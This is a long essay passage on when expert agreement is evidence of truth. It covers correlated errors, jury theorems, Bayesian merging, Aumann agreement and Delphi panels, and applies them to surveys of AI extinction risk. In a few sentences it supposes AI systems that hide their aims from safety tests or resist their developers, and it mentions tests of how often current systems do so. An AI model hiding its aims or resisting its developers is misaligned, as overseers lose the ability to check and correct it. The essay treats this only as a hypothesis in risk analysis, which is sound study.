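In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved that majority votes can be more reliable in larger groups. Suppose jurors vote on a question with two possible answers, each juror has the same probability above one half of being right, and whether one juror is right is independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right then rises with each pair of jurors added and approaches certainty. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.

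Voting in secret is not enough to make experts' judgments independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that jurors who never speak to one another can still be wrong together because they heard the same witness or learned the same methods. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption fails in many expert panels because the experts rely on the same evidence, which can mislead them all.

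For example, suppose the evidence is good in three cases out of four, and each juror is then right 70% of the time. In the fourth case the evidence is misleading, and each juror is right only 30% of the time. Overall, each juror is right in 60% of cases, as before. But the majority of a very large jury is right only when the evidence is good, so its accuracy can't rise above 75%. Nobody can tell from the vote count whether the evidence was misleading, because the jury splits about 70 to 30 either way.

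If an estimate of extinction risk is meant to be the probability that the available evidence supports, experts who correctly follow misleading evidence have made no error, even though the evidence points away from what will happen. They share an error if they all misread the evidence or all overlook the same part of it.

Correlation also makes complete agreement less trustworthy. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels of AI advisers answering questions with one right and one wrong answer. Independent advisers would disagree on about 95% of the questions and be unanimously wrong on one in 20 million. When the hidden variables that determine whether each adviser is right had a correlation of 0.5, the advisers disagreed on only 63% of the questions and were unanimously wrong on one in 66. These figures imply that a unanimous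 answer is wrong about one time in a million if the advisers are independent, but about one time in 25 with the 0.5 correlation.

### When unanimity lowers confidence

In the simulations, unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. An answer can also be less likely to be true when everyone agrees on it than when fewer people do. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with witnesses trying to identify the culprit in a police line-up.

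The error rates come from an experiment with simulated crimes. In a fair line-up, a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% if the suspect is innocent. But one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else in it. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Before any witness arrives, the probability of guilt is 50%.

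The table applies Bayes' rule to these figures when every witness picks the suspect.

| Witnesses, all in agreement | Probability of guilt if no line-up is biased | Probability of guilt if 1% are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 91% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 59% |
| 13 | Over 99.99% | 52% |

Confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. The first few identifications are mostly evidence of guilt, because an innocent person in a fair line-up would rarely be picked several times in a row. As the run of agreement grows, bias in the line-up becomes the more likely explanation. Even a guilty suspect has only a 0.14% chance of being picked by all ten of ten witnesses in a fair line-up, compared with 35% in a biased one. In a biased line-up the witnesses' choices don't depend on guilt, so the probability of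 guilt falls back towards the 50% it started from.

A witness who disagrees can strengthen the case against a suspect. The probability of guilt is 82% if nine out of ten witnesses pick the suspect, but 97% if only eight do. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. They caution that their curves for the court are probably not exact, partly because judges who talk to one another don't vote independently.

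The result depends on the kind of failure. In another of their examples, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, and some pots contain an additive that makes the test come out "British" wherever they were made. If 80% of the pots with the additive are British, a long run of "British" results leaves an 80% probability that the pot is British. If the additive only makes the test less accurate, confidence falls for a while, then rises towards certainty as more "British" results arrive.

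### When this applies to a risk survey

A risk survey can produce the same effect if independent experts would normally disagree and some failure could make them agree whatever the truth is. In the invented panel, all five answers lie between 8% and 12%. If independent experts' answers to questions like this follow a bell curve in log-odds, usually with a standard deviation of 1.5, five of them would be this close together only about once in 2,500 surveys.

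Suppose a reader initially saw a 1% chance that all five had copied their figure from one report, and that panels of copiers agree this closely half the time. After seeing the answers, she should put the probability of copying at about 93%. The five answers would then count as roughly one opinion, and she should move most of the way back to her belief before the survey. That earlier belief may be far from 50%, which was only the starting point in the line-up example.

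But experts in a survey can also agree closely because strong evidence has settled the question, a possibility the line-up model leaves out. If the reader had also given a 1% chance to experiments that would bring the experts this close together half the time, she should now give copying and experiments about 48% each. She can't tell from the closeness of the answers which one happened. Unanimity counts against the line-up because the model assumes that witnesses have low accuracy. If witnesses were right 99% of the time in a fair line-up, all ten would usually identify a guilty suspect, and the probability of guilt when they all agreed would be above 99%.

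AI researchers are also far from unanimous in current surveys, so the effect would matter more for Kauk's survey of language models, whose answers were much closer together.

### Estimating the correlation from questions with known answers

To estimate r, an analyst can ask a panel many questions whose answers are known or soon will be, then check whether the experts tend to make similar errors on the same questions. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, did this for 40 panels of at least ten experts each, with 586 questions in total. The experts gave a range for each quantity, and Cooke recorded where the true value fell in each range, with a value near the top meaning that the expert had guessed too low. The average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39.

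If that figure is a reasonable proxy for r, a panel of ten counts as about 2.2 independent experts, and even an enormous panel counts as fewer than 2.6. Agreement within a panel also didn't predict how well the panel performed. When an expert's ranges often succeeded or failed together with the others', that was a good sign on panels that were accurate overall and a bad sign on panels that weren't.

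The analyst has to correlate the experts' errors, not their answers. Cooke explains that every expert will give a large number for the volume of a volcanic eruption in cubic metres and a small one for the weekly growth of its lava dome in metres, so their answers will be correlated even if their mistakes aren't. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Part of that correlation may come from accurate forecasts rather than shared errors.

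Adding experts makes the estimate of r only slightly more precise, because each question gives just one value of their shared error, however many people answer it. With 14 questions, the average number in the panels that Cooke and others have collected, an estimate of the shared error's variance would typically be off by about 40%.

Yes/no questions add another difficulty, because the outcome doesn't reveal what probability the evidence supported. Suppose two forecasters correctly give a coin about a 50% chance of landing heads, with tiny independent errors. Judged by the outcome, both are about 50 points too low when it lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation close to 1, although neither has made a real mistake. Numerical questions have the same problem to some extent, since an unforeseeable surprise shifts everyone's error in the same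 direction. Cooke's 0.39 may therefore overstate how much experts share errors in reading the evidence.

With enough yes/no questions, an analyst can look for shared mistakes by checking the panel's calibration. If events that the whole panel put at about 10% happen 30% of the time, the panel's odds are too low by a factor of almost four. This check finds only errors that point in the same direction across many questions.

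Even a precise value of r might not apply to extinction. On questions that resolve within a few years, forecasters probably err by misjudging things like how fast a test score will rise, and they soon learn from the results where they went wrong. Estimates of extinction by 2100 depend much more on general arguments, such as those about whether a very capable system would resist its developers. If everyone makes the same mistake about those arguments, no result has yet corrected it, which suggests a higher r for extinction. But experts weigh the arguments very differently, which could make their individual errors so large that r is lower.

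The choice of r strongly affects how much a reader should trust the average. In this model, the variance of the shared error equals the spread multiplied by r/(1−r). In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the quartiles were about 1% and 25% and the median was 10%. If the log-odds follow a bell curve, the spread, measured as their variance, is about 6.7. With an r of 0.1, a typical shared error would multiply or divide the odds by about 2.4, so a target between 4% and 21% would be unsurprising. With Cooke's 0.39, the factor would be about 8 and the range 1% to 47%. The survey answers fit both values of r equally well.

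## When is agreement evidence that the experts are right?

Agreement is good evidence when the experts would probably not have agreed on a wrong answer. The best case is a panel whose members start with very different views, stay open to being wrong, and converge as they see the same evidence. A shared starting point can't explain their agreement, and if they never saw one another's answers, neither can copying.

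### Two people and a bent coin

Ann and Bob are watching tosses of a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time, but neither of them knows this. Ann expects 80% heads, about as firmly as if she had already seen eight heads in ten tosses. Bob expects 20%, as if he had seen two heads in ten tosses. Each then adds the real tosses to the imaginary ones.

| Real tosses | Heads | Ann's estimate | Bob's estimate | Gap |
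|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 10 | 6 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 100 | 60 | 61.8% | 56.4% | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60.2% | 59.6% | 0.6 points |

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains. It concerns two people who observe the same endless stream of data and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The main condition is that they agree on which events are possible (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). Each can then be certain that their forecasts will merge: the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink towards zero.

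The theorem also has a one-sided version, which links agreement to truth. If Ann has ruled out nothing that Bob considers possible, Bob can be certain that her forecasts will approach his. The same holds when the true chances take the place of Bob's beliefs, so someone who has ruled out nothing that could really happen will eventually forecast as well as someone who knows those chances.

The condition is stricter than it sounds. If Bob were certain that the coin was fair, no number of tosses would change his mind. If he were certain of 50% and Ann of 50.1%, each would rule out the long-run share of heads that the other expected, and their estimates would never converge. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* makes a related point about theories of learning in general and calls for substantive restrictions on people's initial beliefs.

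### When more data misleads or divides

People can come to agree without being right if the truth isn't among the possibilities they consider. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, belief still concentrates on a limited set of models. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a more general version, in which belief gathers around the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse, on average, a model predicts each observation than the true probabilities would. People can therefore become certain of a wrong model because it predicts better than the others they considered.

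Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a dealer has told Ann and Bob that the rate must be either 30% or 80%. Ann gives the 80% model a probability of 95%, and Bob gives it 5%, so they forecast heads on the next toss with probabilities of 77.5% and 32.5%. They then see 60 heads in 100 tosses. This result is about 6,200 times as probable on the 80% model as on the 30% model, so both become more than 99% sure of the 80% model. Their forecasts, which were 45 points apart, now differ by less than a fifth of a point. But their average forecast has moved from 55% to about 80%, so it is now 20 points from the true rate instead of 5.

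Ann and Bob could discover their mistake by checking how well the winning model fits the data. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, fewer than one in 100,000 runs of 100 tosses would produce 60 or fewer heads. Agreement on a model is more trustworthy if the model also predicts the data well.

Berk also showed that belief need not settle at all. Suppose the coin is fair, but Ann and Bob consider only two models, a 40% chance of heads and a 60% chance. Both models are equally far from the truth, so the evidence for one over the other depends only on the difference between the number of heads and tails, which swings without limit in both directions. After many tosses, Ann and Bob will usually both be almost certain of the same model, but from time to time they will switch to the other. A survey would usually find them in close agreement, but the model they agreed on would depend on when the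 survey took place.

People can also disagree widely even after seeing unlimited data. The standard theorems assume that everyone knows how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even vanishingly small doubts about those probabilities can cause large and lasting disagreement.

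For example, two experts might both give a 50% chance that a type of AI system is dangerous, and then test it thousands of times. Both are almost sure that a dangerous system would fail 70% of the tests and a safe one 30%. But each allows a small chance that the tests work differently and half of them fail. The first expert gives this result a 1% chance if the system is dangerous and 0.1% if it is safe, while the second gives it 0.1% if the system is dangerous and 1% if it is safe. If half the tests fail, the first expert will raise her estimate to 91% and the second will lower his to 9%. More tests won't bring them closer, because they already know the failure rate and disagree about what it means. Their estimates would be the same even if the 1% and 0.1% chances were both a thousand times smaller.

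These experts disagree only because the result surprises them both. If 70% of the tests had failed, both would have become almost certain of danger. In a 2008 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues also work out when small doubts lead only to small disagreements. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that experts will usually stay divided, but it does suggest that when they agree about an ambiguous result, they may have learned to interpret such results in the same way.

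### Does AI risk supply the right data?

Extinction doesn't repeat, so no expert can watch a thousand cases as Ann and Bob watch a thousand tosses. The merging theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement can take. It allows two experts to disagree until 2100 and agree only once they have seen whether humanity survived.

Learning the answer to a yes/no question also differs from learning a coin's bias. Evidence that two experts interpret in the same way doesn't change the gap between their log-odds, so their percentages converge only when both approach 0% or 100%. Suppose they start at 1% and 60%. Evidence that is 100 times as probable if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one takes them to about 0.01% and 1.5%, which looks like agreement. From the same starting estimates, equally strong evidence in the other direction takes them to about 50% and 99%.

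Experts could still converge on estimates near 10% if they learned about something measurable that those estimates depend on. Researchers can repeatedly test how often current AI systems hide their aims, and a thousand trials could lead experts to agree on that rate, as with the coin. If the experts also agreed on how the rate affects the chance of catastrophe, their overall estimates would converge too. But they would first have to agree on whether results from today's systems apply to much more capable ones. More trials on today's systems can't settle that, and in the work of Acemoglu and colleagues, this kind of doubt keeps people from agreeing. Shared data can therefore explain agreement about test results much better than agreement about extinction.

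### Agreeing without pooling what you know

Ann and Bob saw the same tosses, but experts usually know different things. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that even then, two people with the same priors must give an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Priors are the probabilities they would have given before learning anything private. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

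The theorem relies on disagreement being informative. If Ann says 10% and Bob still says 60% after hearing her, she learns that he must have evidence strong enough to outweigh the evidence implied by her estimate. He learns the same about her. They can't both ignore this unless one doubts the other's reasoning or they started from different priors. Experts on AI risk have publicly disagreed for years, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false for them, and the assumption of common priors is an obvious candidate.

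*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) adds to Aumann's theorem an account of how people reach agreement. It shows that two people with common priors can come to agree by repeatedly announcing and revising their probabilities. If each person's private information can take only finitely many forms, they agree after a finite number of rounds. But the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their information.

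Suppose AI systems hide their aims by one of two methods, and safety tests miss one of the two. A catastrophe will follow if the systems use the method that the tests miss. One expert knows only which method the systems use, and her colleague knows only which method the tests miss. Both say 50%, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's answer. They agree even though their combined knowledge would settle whether the catastrophe is coming.

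Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare in theory. Suppose both experts had started out thinking there was a 51% chance that the tests would miss the first method. The first expert would then say 51% if the systems use that method and 49% if they use the other. Her colleague could work out from her answer what she knows, and so whether the catastrophe is coming. This requires exact answers and a good understanding of how the other person reasons. In a survey, she would probably round either answer to 50%, which would hide what she knows.

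Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also construct cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for many rounds and then suddenly agree. Each repetition lets the listener rule out some of the things the speaker might have known. A long disagreement can therefore end abruptly without anyone running a new experiment or giving in.

### Whether followers add weight

Someone who can't judge the experts' arguments may be tempted to count how many experts are on each side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that extra believers don't always add weight. His argument has four steps:

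1. An expert's belief supports a claim if she is more likely to hold it when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. Once you know that one expert believes the claim, a second expert's agreement adds support only if she is more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong.
3. A blind follower agrees with him in both cases.
4. Blind followers therefore add nothing, however many there are.

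Suppose the first expert is four times as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. If you started at 50%, learning that he believes it should move you to 80%. If a second expert would agree with him 80% of the time whether he was right or wrong, her agreement should leave you at 80%, even though she doesn't always follow him. If she would agree 80% of the time when he was right but only 40% when he was wrong, her agreement should move you to 89%.

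According to Goldman, a second expert can add weight to the first expert's view without being completely independent of the first. She can run her own experiment, or she can listen to the first expert's reasons and look for flaws in them. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* (2006) that dependent opinions can add evidence, and that Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey makes a related case in a 2013 paper, which Barnett explains and criticises in *Belief Dependence*. Lackey distinguishes parroting a source from relying on it autonomously, which includes assessing its reliability and watching for reasons to doubt it. In Barnett's example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first checked that Beth was good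 at logic, his copying is evidence of her ability, and therefore evidence that her answer is right, even if he never looked at the problem.

Coady and Lackey seem right that sensible followers can add evidence, but if they only vet the source, they can't make its answer more reliable than the best source of that kind would be. Suppose Beth is equally likely to be a strong student, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Her answer then has a 70% chance of being right. If Chad copies strong students 90% of the time and guessers 30% of the time, seeing him copy Beth raises that chance to 80%. This satisfies Goldman's second step, because Chad is more likely to agree with Beth when she is right. But however many classmates vet Beth like this, the chance can't rise above 90%, because they are only judging whether she is a strong student, not checking her answer.

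People who think for themselves can also count as a single opinion. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn judges the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people judge it from how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, everyone has equally good evidence for their method, and nobody ever misapplies it. When Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an outsider should be about 50% confident in each answer. The millions are thinking rationally for themselves, but once you know one of their answers you know them all. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds no evidence if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you had already heard.

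### What could explain a consensus

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller asks what best explains a consensus. He thinks it probably reflects knowledge if it meets three conditions, each a matter of degree. The people who agree must share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Several different kinds of evidence must seem to support their conclusion. And the people must be socially diverse, so that a common interest or background is unlikely to explain their agreement.

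Survey answers meet the first condition poorly. Miller accepts Steve Fuller's distinction between people who reach a conclusion by shared standards and people who happen to hold the same belief for their own reasons. Poll respondents are the standard example of the second case, an accidental consensus, because they may understand the question differently and a new wording could change how many of them agree. By this test, a cluster of answers at 10% isn't yet the kind of consensus that could show knowledge.

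But private answers can reveal disagreements that a joint statement hides. In one of Miller's examples, leading geneticists issued a joint report in 1956 for the US National Academy of Sciences on the effects of atomic radiation. They concealed major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject. An anonymous survey might have revealed those disagreements. Miller's account also concerns groups that jointly accept a theory, so it doesn't apply directly to people who each state a probability.

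Miller illustrates the need for diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Population studies and chemical analyses both support it, but tobacco companies paid for all of them, which makes the variety of the evidence much less impressive. Goldman cites a real comparison of cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

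Even a diverse group can agree for bad reasons. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists wrongly agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Three influences with different origins favoured this mistake. According to Miller, a prominent scientist seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies had little interest in a cure that would replace long-term use of their antacids.

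### Unanimity or a few dissenters

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a theory with a few expert critics can deserve more confidence than one that every expert accepts, because of groupthink. He defines groupthink as a process in which a majority forms and virtually everyone else adopts its opinion without considering the evidence. This tends to produce unanimity. When fallible experts judge for themselves, some usually dissent even from a true theory.

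In his main example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts has a 90% chance of judging the theory correctly. The theory gets the most support if 95 experts accept it. Complete agreement still supports the theory, but only about as much as a majority of 86 would.

The effect is easy to reproduce with invented figures. If the theory is true and the 49 remaining experts think for themselves, all of them will accept it only about 0.6% of the time, but exactly 44 will accept it 18% of the time. Suppose groupthink would produce unanimity 30% of the time and exactly 95 supporters 5% of the time, whether or not the theory is true. Unanimity is then only about three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, while a count of exactly 95 supporters is about 370 times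 as likely.

Unanimity would be excellent evidence if the experts were reliable enough, as with the witnesses at the police line-up. Dellsén therefore excludes questions that strong evidence has settled, such as whether the Earth is round. He also treats experts as either accepting a theory or not, so his argument doesn't apply directly to percentage estimates. In a separate paper, *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, he argues that disagreement on other questions in a field can also be a reason to trust the experts where they agree. For example, if AI researchers disagree strongly about when advanced systems will arrive, their agreement on some other point is less likely to come from a habit of conforming.

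### Worried safety leaders and doubtful superforecasters

The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. The two groups answered different questions, but that probably explains only part of the gap. The philosophers' tests can help judge how much weight each group's agreement deserves.

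Goldman's test is whether a group would hold its view even if the view were wrong. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so leaders at a safety summit would give high estimates whether the evidence for danger was strong or weak. Superforecasters are chosen for their accurate forecasts on other subjects, so this selection effect doesn't apply to them. But if they mostly start from how often similar events have happened, they will give low estimates whether or not AI is dangerous, because humanity has never gone extinct.

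Members of each group may also agree because they share sources or methods. Many safety leaders probably learned the case for high risk from the same few authors, and many superforecasters probably use the same rules of thumb for unfamiliar events. Even if they apply these ideas carefully, their answers may add little to one another's. The most informative estimates would be those nobody could have predicted from the person's group, such as that of a superforecaster who studied the arguments for danger and moved to 30%, or of a safety researcher who studied them and moved to 1%.

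Estimates varied widely within each group, but all 59 leaders gave at least 5%, so they were unanimous that the risk is substantial. Dellsén's worry about unanimity applies here despite the spread, because members of a group can borrow a general view from one another and still choose their own numbers. The leaders' unanimity is therefore weak evidence of a substantial risk, though selection explains it at least as well as groupthink does. There was some dissent among the superforecasters, most but not all of whom gave less than 1%.

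Both groups could improve their case on Miller's second condition. Worried researchers can cite laboratory tests and general arguments about how capable systems would behave, while doubtful forecasters can cite history and the number of things that would have to go wrong. This evidence would count for more if people who had expected the opposite result had collected it. As things stand, neither group deserves much extra weight for its size, so an outsider has to judge the arguments themselves or how well each group has forecast other events.

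### Why wide disagreement doesn't mean that nobody knows

A wide spread of estimates proves that some experts are far from the probability that the evidence supports. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the odds at the upper quartile were about 33 times the odds at the lower quartile. Whatever the supported probability is, its odds must differ from those at one of the quartiles by a factor of at least √33, or about 5.7. At least a quarter of the respondents were therefore off by at least that factor. But even with these quartiles, half of the respondents could have been very close to the supported probability.

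Doctors in the 1980s would have been wrong to conclude from the disagreement about ulcers that nobody knew the cause. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had good evidence that bacteria caused them, and it was no weaker because most specialists disagreed. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, argues that science has often progressed without consensus. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* adds that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that a minority which others can't dismiss improves the group's deliberation.

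The spread can also grow without anyone knowing less. Goldman thinks creationists would deserve less trust than evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. Adding creationists to a survey of geologists about the age of the Earth would make the answers extremely far apart, but the geologists would know as much as before.

An outsider who sees only a wide spread can't tell whether all the experts are guessing or a few of them know the answer. Suppose only ten members of a panel of a hundred have seen a decisive experiment. If they share the results, the panel's estimates should narrow around the ten's answer, even if it was far from the panel's average. Pressure to conform would usually pull the ten towards the majority instead. A panel that moves towards a well-informed minority is therefore more likely to have learned something than one that closes in on its own average,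 unless the minority includes the panel's most famous members.

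## What can make estimates narrow without new evidence about the risk?

Estimates can narrow because experts see one another's answers, have all heard the same number, or are replaced by different respondents, or because someone has rewritten the question. Researchers have tested several of these causes, but mostly on students, online volunteers and members of the public, so the tests show only what could happen on a panel of AI experts.

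### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six facts about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of murders in a year. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw no other answers, the average of the group's last answers, or everyone's last answers, depending on the question. The researchers paid them for accuracy, not for agreeing with the group.

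When students saw each other's answers, the spread fell, but the group's average didn't become reliably more accurate. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's answers. The students became more confident as well. Suppose the true number is 300, and a group's first answers run from 200 to 900 and average 550. If everyone moves close to the average, the final answers might run from 500 to 600. The average is as wrong as before, but the range no longer includes 300.

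It was reasonable for the students to revise their answers. The average usually has a smaller error than a typical member's answer, so moving towards it tends to make a person's answer more accurate. But outsiders lose information, because the final answers no longer show how unsure the group was at the start.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* that a group's average estimate can become more accurate as its members' answers converge. They recruited 1,360 people online, put them in groups of 40, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Each person gave a first answer and then revised it twice. In some groups, everyone saw the average answer of a few other members, and all members had equal influence. The average improved in these groups because people with worse first answers tended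 to revise more.

Suppose the truth is 100 and two people estimate 110 and 180, so their average is 145. If each moves halfway to the average, their estimates become 127.5 and 162.5, and the average is still 145. If the more accurate person moves only 10% of the way and the less accurate one moves 60%, their estimates become 113.5 and 159, and the average falls to about 136. Their estimates get closer in both cases, but the average becomes more accurate only in the second.

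In other groups, one person was at the centre and everyone else saw only that person's answer. The group's average moved towards that person's first answer, which made the error more likely to grow. Public debate about AI risk is probably somewhat similar, since almost everyone in the field sees the percentages given by a few famous researchers, while most other people's go unseen.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Lorenz and colleagues found little improvement in the average rather than a large decline, and their 12 groups might have been too few to reveal a modest gain. Both teams found that narrowing alone is little evidence of accuracy. Whether accuracy improves depends on who changes their answer. When guessing the number of sweets in a jar, people with poor answers may sense that they are guessing. It is much less clear that the AI experts with the worst estimates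 of extinction risk know this about their own.

### A panel that saw its own answers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 24 AI risks published in June 2026, is the largest recent survey to show AI experts one another's answers. Its 272 experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November.

The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be by 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming organisations took no new measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the risks, and dangerous capabilities had the highest, at 21.5%. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but five risks remained above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more.

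Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers and anonymous comments from other members. Anonymity should have stopped them from deferring to famous colleagues, but they could still see which answers were popular. At least some experts also saw an AI-written summary of the comments. If such a summary left out a good argument, everyone who relied on it would have missed that argument.

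The study doesn't report how much the spread of the probability estimates changed from round to round, so we can't tell from the 21.5% whether the experts converged. The team set no threshold for consensus on these estimates, because each expert gave a distribution instead of one answer. It did set one for ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Consensus on those ratings required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median.

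The study also had a second condition for consensus, but describes it in two ways. The methods section says that more than 60% of experts must choose the median itself, while the supplement says more than 50%. If 55% of a panel say 4, 20% say 3, 20% say 5 and 5% say 2, the panel has reached consensus by the supplement's rule but not by the methods section's. Whether the number of agreed items appears to grow would therefore depend on which rule the analyst used in each round.

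Agreement was also much more common at the top of the scale. Of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the threshold, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The experts may have agreed more about the extreme cases, but the scale also stopped at 5, "extremely vulnerable", so someone who thought a group's position was far worse than that would have given the same rating as someone who thought the label was accurate.

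The team defends repeated rounds on the grounds that they remove "artificial disagreement", which arises when experts misunderstand a definition or haven't thought a question through. Suppose two experts agree that AI has a 30% chance of causing $100 billion in losses by 2030 and a 2% chance of killing a million people. Asked for the risk of a catastrophe, one thinks only of deaths and answers 2%, while the other thinks of money and answers about 30%. Once they read each other's comments, they may both answer about 30%. The gap of about 28 points closes although neither has changed their mind about AI, and the new answers are better because they concern the same event.

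The scale was easy to misunderstand in this way. For instance, a loss of $50 billion was too large for the "severe" level, which stopped at $10 billion, and too small for the catastrophic one. Some confusion also remained after the feedback. In a later round, one expert asked whether "harm" meant the total harm or the harm compared with a world without AI. Experts also disagreed about whether the question on the welfare of AI systems concerned harm to the systems or to people, and the team left that risk out of its main charts.

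Some comments also suggest that the experts didn't simply follow the majority. One expert was surprised that so few others saw a high risk of toxic content in the arts and entertainment sector, and another dismissed several colleagues' view of biased AI as "mere hand-waving". The team chose these excerpts from a larger pool, so we can't tell from them how common such resistance was.

The rounds are harder to compare because the survey carried each expert's earlier answers forward. Experts who did nothing kept their old answers, whether or not they still believed them. Also, 58 of the 272 experts didn't complete all three rounds, which alone could have narrowed the spread.

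In a smaller Delphi study on education, described in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), experts had reached consensus on 29 of 48 statements after the second round. The team added concrete examples for the third round, and two more statements reached consensus. The interquartile range for "Diversity as Resource" fell from 1.5 points to zero, and the range for "Connected Living" fell from 1.5 to 1.

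These changes fit the idea that clearer questions remove disagreement. But 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same between the last two rounds, so a few people near the quartiles could have caused the falls. Those people might also have been responding to the other experts' ratings instead of the examples. A team could separate the two explanations by giving the examples to half the panel and the group's ratings to the rest.

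### Numbers that everyone has heard

Anchoring is the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen, even if the number is irrelevant. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

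If AI researchers anchor on well-known figures, their estimates could cluster around 5% or 10% without any new evidence. They have had many chances to see 5% and 10%, the medians of the AI Impacts surveys, and Hinton's 10% to 20% is also widely known. Aaron Scher openly repeated a survey result when he publicly stated a 10% chance, so his statement shouldn't count as another independent estimate.

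However, the surveys' history gives some reason to doubt that 5% is a strong anchor. The median was already 5% in 2016, before AI Impacts had published any survey median for respondents to copy. It rose to 10% in December 2024, although 5% had been in circulation for years. Anchoring is still possible, because a few respondents can move the median between these two round numbers.

Rounding can make experts' estimates match even if the experts never speak to one another. Suppose each expert rounds to 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and all five figures are equally common. Any two experts will then give the same answer a fifth of the time, so a match doesn't prove that one copied the other.

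An informal test by the AI Impacts project, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, comes closer to measuring the effect of a published figure. The project asked members of the American public how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and then asked again. The four polls had about 570 participants, 500 of them in the main one.

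In the main poll, 65% of respondents gave the same probability both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people found it more compelling than most of the real ones. Some of the changes were probably noise, especially among people who answered with a slider and couldn't easily select the same number twice.

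The argument that raised people's estimates least was that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to extinction. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post guessed that the 5% figure had lowered the estimates of the many people who started higher. The median starting estimate was 11%, so moving towards 5% would have lowered most people's estimates.

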